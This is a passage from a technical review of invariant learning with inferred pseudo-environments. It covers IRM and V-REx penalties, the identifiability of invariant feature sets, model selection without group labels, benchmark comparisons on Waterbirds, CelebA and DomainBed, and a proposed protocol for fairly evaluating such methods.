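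With $c=1$ and $\mu=0.1$, a shortcut with $a=0.7$ and $\gamma=1$ has an influence of 0.6 without a penalty, 0.055 at $\lambda_4=10$ and 0.006 at $\lambda_4=100$. The $\lambda_2$ penalty removes it at $\lambda_2=4.8$. The same penalty removes a stable feature with $a=0.5$ that appears slightly unstable, with $\gamma=0.05$, only at $\lambda_2=48$, so any value between 4.8 and 48 removes the shortcut and keeps the stable feature. But if the split barely varies the shortcut, so that its $\gamma$ is also 0.05, the penalty doesn't remove the shortcut until $\lambda_2=96$, after it has already removed the stable feature.

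The formula is exact for this small model with squared loss, and approximate for other smooth objectives when the feature's influence is close to zero. It also treats $\gamma$ as known. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a finite number of training environments cannot determine the sensitivities uniquely without further assumptions about the structure of the data or its causes.

### Which sets of features count as invariant

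Even a perfect measurement of invariance leaves several possible answers. We saw earlier that the direct causes of the label are the smallest invariant set but not the only one. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* proves that the invariant sets are exactly those that contain every direct cause and no effect of the label. The proof needs three assumptions:

- No environment changes how the direct causes produce the label.
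- For every set that contains an effect of the label, the label's distribution given that set differs between at least two environments.
- The same is true of every set that leaves out a direct cause.

If the second assumption fails, a set that includes an effect of the label, such as colour in Colored MNIST, can pass as invariant. If the third fails, a set can pass while missing a cause. The first assumption is a particular concern for pseudo-environments because an error split selects examples by their labels. The relation between causes and label can therefore change between the subsets even though nothing in the world changed it.

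The paper also shows how unreliable a test of invariance can be on finite samples. In simulations with five environments, two natural designs wrongly rejected the direct causes in 49% and 100% of trials when the relations were linear, although the intended rate was 5%. The paper's chosen design reduced this to 7%, but it rejected a set containing the direct causes and one effect of the label in only 28% of trials, so it usually missed the unwanted feature.

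Very different environments reveal more about which features are unstable, but their inputs may overlap so little that a test cannot distinguish a change in the inputs from a change in their relation to the label. An environment's data provide no evidence about invariance for inputs of which it has no examples.

### Measuring invariance without the training penalty

Tang and Liu (2024), in *CRIC*, proposed a separate score for invariant representations. It takes the relation between features and label in environment $e'$ and uses it to predict the average label in environment $e$:

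$$q_\Phi(e,e')=\mathbb{E}_{e'}\big[\rho(x)\,\mathbb{E}_{e'}[\,y\mid\Phi(x)\,]\big], \qquad \rho(x)=\frac{P_e(x)}{P_{e'}(x)}.$$

The ratio $\rho$ reweights the inputs of $e'$ to resemble those of $e$, and can be estimated with a classifier trained to distinguish the two environments. If the representation is invariant, the reweighted average label from $e'$ equals the true average label in $e$. CRIC sums the squared differences between these two averages over all pairs of environments, then divides by the same sum for the raw inputs. A score below 1 indicates that the representation is more invariant than the raw inputs.

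On five years of stock-market data, with each year as an environment, IRMv1 had a CRIC score of 0.36 on the test years and V-REx had a score of 0.14. Tang and Liu point out that a constant representation scores zero, so CRIC needs to be used alongside a measure of accuracy.

Their estimator has a more serious problem. The definition uses the relation between features and label in each environment separately, but the estimator replaces all of these with the one shared classifier. For any fixed function $h$, reweighting gives

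$$\mathbb{E}_{e'}[\rho(x)\,h(x)]=\mathbb{E}_e[h(x)],$$

whether or not $h$ relies on a shortcut. With enough data and an accurate ratio, every difference in the estimate therefore vanishes, for ERM as well as for IRM. What remains is sampling error and error in the ratio, and a model with smaller outputs tends to get a lower score. The published values are therefore weak evidence of invariance.

Fitting a separate classifier in each environment would fix the estimator, but the definition would still compare only averages. In Colored MNIST, the average label is 0.6 for red and −0.6 for green in the first training environment, and 0.8 and −0.8 in the second. Since the colours are equally common, both relations predict an average label of zero, so the difference between them is zero. The denominator is zero for the same reason, so the score is undefined.

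Calibration within each environment is a better check. It groups held-out examples by the model's output and compares the average label in each group across environments. This tests the full invariance condition for the model's output, limited only by the width of the groups and the amount of data. In the example from Kamath and colleagues, it would show that examples with the same output of 0.29 have an average label of 0.38 in one environment and 0.50 in another.

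If someone can edit the suspected shortcut, they can test whether a model relies on it without needing environments. Grunenwald and colleagues did this with film reviews, where one actor's name accompanied positive reviews in training and another's accompanied negative ones. Inserting the misleading name at test time lowered ERM's accuracy from 75.9% to 57.4%. With a penalty weight of 100, IRM's accuracy fell only from 71.6% to 67.1%, though it was less accurate than ERM before the insertion. Accuracy is best reported separately for each class, because a fall in one and a rise in the other can cancel in the average.

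### What to report from pseudo-environments

A zero penalty supports one kind of claim, about test data that mix the pseudo-environments in any proportions. The claim depends on which penalty is used, and it assumes that the penalty is zero because of the underlying distributions, not because the model has memorised the training data.

| Penalty that is zero | What holds for every mixture |
|---|---|
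| IRMv1 | Rescaling the predictions would not lower the loss |
| V-REx | The average loss stays the same |
| Regret, with flexible local classifiers | No other classifier on the same features would do better |
| Class-conditional matching | The average prediction for each class stays the same |

The range of environments this covers depends on the split. If we divide Colored MNIST by whether colour agrees with the label, mixtures of the two subsets include every level of colour agreement from 0% to 100%. The test environment is one of these mixtures, with 10% of its images from the agreeing subset. Mixtures of the noisy brightness bins described earlier cover only 83% to 87% agreement, so anything outside that range is extrapolation. Neither split supports a claim about a watermark that predicts the label equally well in both subsets.

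Researchers should therefore name the penalty and the split, state whether they used held-out examples for the measurement, and give the range over which each suspected shortcut varied. They should claim robustness only to that variation. Even a correct claim can be useless. For example, the harmful split by shape agreement supports the claim that the colour predictor is robust to changes in how often shape matches the label, because those changes don't affect its loss.

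## How to select a model and compare methods fairly

A method that builds its own environments can still depend on group labels through the choice of its settings, such as when to stop training the reference model and how large to make the penalty weight. Researchers often choose the settings with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set that has group labels, even though the training data has none. Two methods described as needing no group labels may therefore have used very different amounts of label information to choose their settings.

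### Four levels of access

*ProME* sorts published results by how each method used group labels. The table gives a selection, averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments.

| Group labels used for | Method | Average worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | ERM | 59.1% |
| Nothing | XRM with Group DRO | 83.1% |
| Choosing settings | EIIL | 76.3% |
| Choosing settings | JTT | 79.0% |
| Choosing settings and refitting the last layer | DFR | 83.8% |
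| Choosing settings and refitting the last layer | ProME | 87.0% |
| Training and choosing settings | Group DRO | 83.4% |

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) freezes all but the last layer of a trained network and refits that layer on held-out data in which every group has equal weight. It needs group labels only for the held-out data, yet it does about as well as Group DRO, which needs them for every training example. LfF is on the same level as EIIL and JTT. FEED and feature clustering need no group labels in principle, but someone still has to choose their settings. ZIN needs an auxiliary variable, which this scale doesn't include.

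The results for EIIL on Adult-Confounded, for SCILL and for GUIDE belong on a fifth level, where researchers chose the settings using test data. They show what a method can do with ideal settings, which nobody has in practice.

The scores in the table come from different papers with different tuning, and even the baseline varies widely between them. ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 60.0% in the original study by Sagawa and colleagues and 76.1% in *Discovering environments with XRM* when group labels guided the choice of settings. That 16-point gap is larger than most of the differences between the methods above. EIIL's quoted score on CelebA also differs, at 77.8% in the XRM paper and 83.3% in *ProME*.

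Even within one paper, the methods being compared may have access to different labels. In one comparison on Waterbirds, *ProME* reports 90.3% for its margin split and 86.8% for a split by ERM loss, but the margin version used group labels from the training set to compute its class prototypes. In a matched test without those labels, the margin split scored 90.3% and a split by loss scored 91.6%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

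### Why average validation accuracy picks the shortcut

Without group labels, the obvious way to choose settings is by average accuracy on held-out data from the training pool, but this can favour models that rely on spurious features. On Colored MNIST, a model that relies on colour scores 85% on such data, while one that relies on shape scores 75%. If we try a range of penalty weights and keep the model with the best average, we keep one whose penalty was too weak to stop it relying on colour, even if a stronger penalty worked as intended.

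On Waterbirds, the rule gives very little weight to the group that matters, waterbirds on land, which makes up 1.2% of the training images. Raising accuracy on this group from 60% to 90% adds only about 0.35 points to average accuracy on data with the same mix, and a loss of 0.4 points on the other images would cancel the gain.

*Discovering environments with XRM* collects worst-group accuracies for three methods with and without group labels in the validation set. Each cell gives the accuracy with the labels, then without them.

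| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LfF | 78.0%, then 75.0% | 77.2%, then 53.0% | 70.2%, then 57.3% |
| EIIL | 78.7%, then 64.5% | 77.8%, then 41.7% | 70.0%, then 64.7% |
| JTT | 86.7%, then 71.2% | 81.1%, then 48.3% | 72.6%, then 65.1% |

ERM without group labels scored 70.4%, 63.3% and 70.7% on the same three tasks, beating EIIL on all three and LfF and JTT on CelebA and MultiNLI. The comparison may slightly favour ERM, because the XRM paper chose ERM's settings with class labels instead of group labels, while the other methods' scores come from earlier publications that may have used a weaker rule. Even so, most of these methods' advantage over ERM seems to depend on the validation labels.

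### What can replace it

The best replacement is a small validation set with group labels, scored by worst-group accuracy. The size of the smallest group limits the precision of this score. With 100 labelled examples in that group and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error is 4 points, so the set can rule out a model that relies on the shortcut but can't rank two settings that differ by one point.

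A few labelled examples from the place where the model will be used can also be used to select a model. On Colored MNIST, ten labelled test images would usually be enough, since a shape predictor gets seven or eight right on average and a colour predictor gets one.

When neither is available, there are three weaker options:

- **Worst-class accuracy** needs only the ordinary labels. It helps when the shortcut hurts one class more than another, as on Waterbirds, where the rarest group belongs to the rarer class. On Colored MNIST it has no effect, because a colour predictor scores 85% in both classes.
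- **Worst accuracy on inferred groups** extends the partition to the validation set. XRM can do this because neither twin trains on the validation examples. If the split follows colour agreement, a colour predictor scores 0% in its worst group and a shape predictor 75%, so the rule chooses shape. On MCOLOR it would make the same choice, which is wrong there, so the selection repeats any mistake in the partition.
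- **Leaving out one recorded environment** means training on the others and validating on the one left out. This works only if the shortcut fails there. In both training environments of Colored MNIST, colour is right at least 80% of the time, so this rule would also choose colour.

A low invariance penalty is not a safe criterion, for the reasons given in the previous section.

### The 2021 benchmark and its successors

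*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) introduced the DomainBed benchmark. With equal tuning for every method, neither IRM nor the other methods consistently beat ERM. The benchmark used recorded domains, such as photographs and sketches, so poor pseudo-environments can't explain the result.

Later studies mostly reach the same conclusion. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) cites this benchmark and two others, from 2021 and 2024, for the observation that ERM frequently outperforms invariance methods on realistic data. The paper gives two reasons. The training environments often do not determine which features are invariant, and even when they do, the invariant features alone may predict poorly in the environment where the model will be used.

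*Discovering environments with XRM* revisited five DomainBed data sets using CORAL, which matches feature statistics across environments and has no IRM penalty. The table gives averages we computed from the published scores.

| | ERM | CORAL, recorded domains | CORAL, XRM environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, five data sets | 61.1% | 64.2% | 62.8% |
| Accuracy without DomainNet | 68.5% | 69.8% | 69.5% |
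| Accuracy in the worst domain, five data sets | 46.7% | 49.3% | 49.4% |

The inferred environments did nearly as well as the recorded ones. But two thirds of the gain in average accuracy over ERM from using recorded domains comes from DomainNet, and the gain on the other four data sets is only about a point.

With pretrained networks, the choice of partition and penalty can matter less than how the last layer is fitted. *ProME* starts from such networks, and refitting the last layer with group labels nearly removed the differences between its variants on Waterbirds. On CivilComments, refitting shrank the spread between variants from 10.0 points to 0.3.

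The source of the labels matters for that refit. On Waterbirds, refitting gave 73.8% with group-balanced training data and 92.5% with group-balanced validation data. The gap was smaller on CelebA (87.6% and 89.4%), where the smallest training group has 1,387 images, compared with 56 in Waterbirds. A team with very few minority examples in training therefore gains most from labelling new ones.

### How useful invariance is with finite samples

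Kostin and colleagues ask when knowledge of invariant features helps someone who has plenty of source data but only a few labelled examples from the target, the new setting where the model will be used. Their theory covers linear regression. They start with a list of feature sets that might be invariant, fit one model to each on the source data, and use the target examples to choose among the models.

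The number of target examples needed to choose between models depends on the *margin* $\Delta$, the difference in target risk between a candidate and the best candidate. With unlimited source data and a best candidate that is nearly optimal, about $1/\Delta$ target examples are enough to choose correctly between two models. With fewer, no algorithm can reliably avoid an extra error proportional to $\Delta$. Choosing the model with the lowest error on the target examples in general requires about $1/\Delta^2$ of them.

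Their main example has two causes, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and two effects, $X_3$ and $X_4$:

$$Y = X_1+X_2+U_Y,\qquad X_3=Y+U_3,\qquad X_4=Y+U_4.$$

All the noise terms have variance 1. In the target, $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ each receive an extra shift of size $t$, while $X_4$ keeps its relation to $Y$. The target risks of three models trained on the source are as follows.

| Features used | Target risk | At $t=1$ | At $t=6$ |
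|---|---|---|---|
| Causes only | $1$ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Causes and $X_4$ | $1/2$ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four | $1/3+t^2/9$ | 0.44 | 4.33 |

The model with all four features averages three estimates of $Y$, one of which is off by $t$, so its prediction is off by $t/3$. It predicts better than the best invariant model until $t$ reaches about 1.2, and better than the model that uses only the causes until $t$ reaches about 2.4. Requiring invariance therefore increases prediction error under small shifts but greatly reduces it under large ones.

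The example also shows how IRM can fail under a large shift. Suppose the two source environments differ only in the average of $X_1$. The model with all four features is then optimal in both, with a risk of 1/3 in each, so the penalties are zero. Kostin and colleagues note that IRM, V-REx and Group DRO all return this model, whose target risk grows without limit as $t$ increases. In this simulation, their own procedure comes close to the best invariant model with eight labelled target examples, but four are too few at intermediate shifts.

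Kostin and colleagues also ran two experiments on real data. The first used a light tunnel, a physical apparatus with known causes, and the training data came from three source environments of 10,000 measurements each. Under a strong intervention on one sensor, the ordinary source model had the highest target error. Two methods that use differences between environments did better, and the new procedure reached a low error with few target examples. The second experiment used the activity of ten genes, and no set of features passed the invariance test. They attribute this to unmeasured variables, and they had to fall back on all 512 possible feature sets.

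### Biomedical images without environment labels

In *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026) segment organs and tumours in 3D scans, assuming that the training data have no environment labels. Their six data sets cover changes in scan type, imaging phase, hospital and disease severity.

They argue that invariant features put a ceiling on performance. Let $X_s$ be the stable features and $X_u$ the unstable ones. If the unstable features carry extra information about the label in every environment $e$, then

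$$H_e(Y\mid X_s,X_u) < H(Y\mid X_s),$$

so the best predictor for any given environment uses both. Their method, MaskGen, gives the segmentation network the raw image together with features from anatomix, a frozen network trained on synthetic scans to produce features that change little between scanners. During training it hides a random share of these inputs, so the network can't rely on the raw image alone.

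The Dice score measures the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, on a scale from 0 to 100. On new domains, MaskGen averaged 59.7 over the six data sets, compared with 48.8 for ERM and 58.0 for the strongest competitor, a data augmentation method. The next table gives validation scores for three choices of input.

| Data set | Stable features only | Both, nothing hidden | Both, half hidden |
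|---|---|---|---|
| AMOS (abdominal organs) | 64.4 | 65.1 | 66.6 |
| BraTS (brain tumours) | 41.3 | 41.7 | 47.2 |
| CoW (brain vessels) | 51.7 | 49.0 | 51.0 |
| HVSMR (hearts) | 62.5 | 61.7 | 63.5 |
| PanDG (abdominal scans) | 54.7 | 51.8 | 60.6 |
| Prostate | 83.7 | 84.5 | 87.2 |

Adding the raw image helped on five of the six data sets, but it helped consistently only when training hid part of the input. This supports the claim that stable features alone omit useful information.

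The inequality supports a weaker claim than the paper's title suggests, because it compares the best predictor *for each environment*. Extra information helps only if the model uses it correctly in the new environment. On Colored MNIST, the best predictor for the test environment reverses the colour rule and reaches 90% accuracy, well above the 75% ceiling for shape. But a predictor that learned the colour rule in training scores 10% there.

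The main comparison doesn't include IRM, and the stable features come from a pretrained network instead of an invariance penalty. The study therefore tests whether invariance is useful, but not whether pseudo-environments can produce it. Label access is also a concern, because Diaz and colleagues used validation images to choose what share of inputs to hide, and some validation scores are so close to the scores on new domains (67.4 and 67.5 on AMOS) that these images may have come from the new domains too. They report that fixing the share at one half still beat the tuned competitors.

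### What defenders of invariant learning can reply

Defenders of invariant learning can argue that these benchmarks measure the wrong thing. It aims to limit the damage when a shortcut fails badly, while most benchmarks report average accuracy on new domains where the shortcut may still work. If the shift is small, using every feature is the right choice, and ERM should do better. IRM beat ERM in every case when Grunenwald and colleagues reversed the shortcut at test time, using text data whose environments differed in the shortcut's strength. The light tunnel and the linear example also support this argument.

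This reply is sound, but its defenders need to say in advance which relation they expect to break, and they need environments in which that relation already varies. In the linear example, the shift is large, but IRM still fails because the source environments never varied $X_3$. The second requirement is harder to meet with pseudo-environments, because the partition itself has to supply the variation.

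### A comparison protocol

A fair test of pseudo-environments needs several versions of the same training run, each of which removes one possible explanation for a gain.

| Version | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| ERM | Ordinary training would have done as well |
| Random split, same penalty | Any split would have helped |
| Same pseudo-environments and weights, no penalty | The gain comes from giving rare examples more weight |
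| Upweighting a first model's errors, as in JTT | The errors are useful, but environments add nothing |
| True split, same penalty, where it exists | The penalty can't use even a good partition |
| ERM with the last layer refitted | The group labels did the work |

The random split should come from shuffling the pseudo-environment labels within each class, which preserves each environment's size and class proportions. On Waterbirds, a split by whether each image's background matches its label can serve as the true split.

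Every version should get the same number of tuning trials. Trials spent on the reference model or the partition count towards the total, as do saved networks. On CelebA, *ProME* reached 86.9% when it refitted one saved network, and 89.3% to 89.9% when it could choose from a pool of them. The record should also include computing time. On Waterbirds, XRM took ten minutes, while a competing method, learning to split, took 20 hours on the same type of processor.

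Each seed should repeat the whole procedure, including the reference model and the partition. In *ProME*, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds after refitting had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points across runs. With that much variation, an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference takes about five seeds per version, and the same chance of detecting a 1-point difference takes about 45, far more than the three commonly used.

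**Label access.** All versions should use the same selection rule and labels. If one version refits its last layer with group labels, every version should. The whole comparison is worth running twice, once with no group labels and once with a labelled validation set, because the ranking may change.

The pseudo-environments themselves helped if training on them with the penalty beats four baselines on data where the shortcut fails: ERM, the random split, the same partition without the penalty, and the upweighted errors. The lead should be larger than the variation between seeds. If group labels are available, the lead should also remain after refitting with them, since otherwise a team could skip the partition and refit an ERM model. The pseudo-environments need not match the true split, and on Colored MNIST a good pseudo-split can even beat it.

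If the version without the penalty does equally well, the partition helped only by reweighting the data. If the random split also beats ERM, the gain probably comes from the penalty's general effect on training or from the balance of classes.

Creager and colleagues came close to this design on Adult-Confounded, where EIIL lost about ten points without the penalty and IRM on random environments did far worse. We would expect this pattern if both the penalty and the inferred environments help, but they chose settings by test accuracy. On Waterbirds, the penalty helps *ProME* only before the method refits its last layer with group labels.
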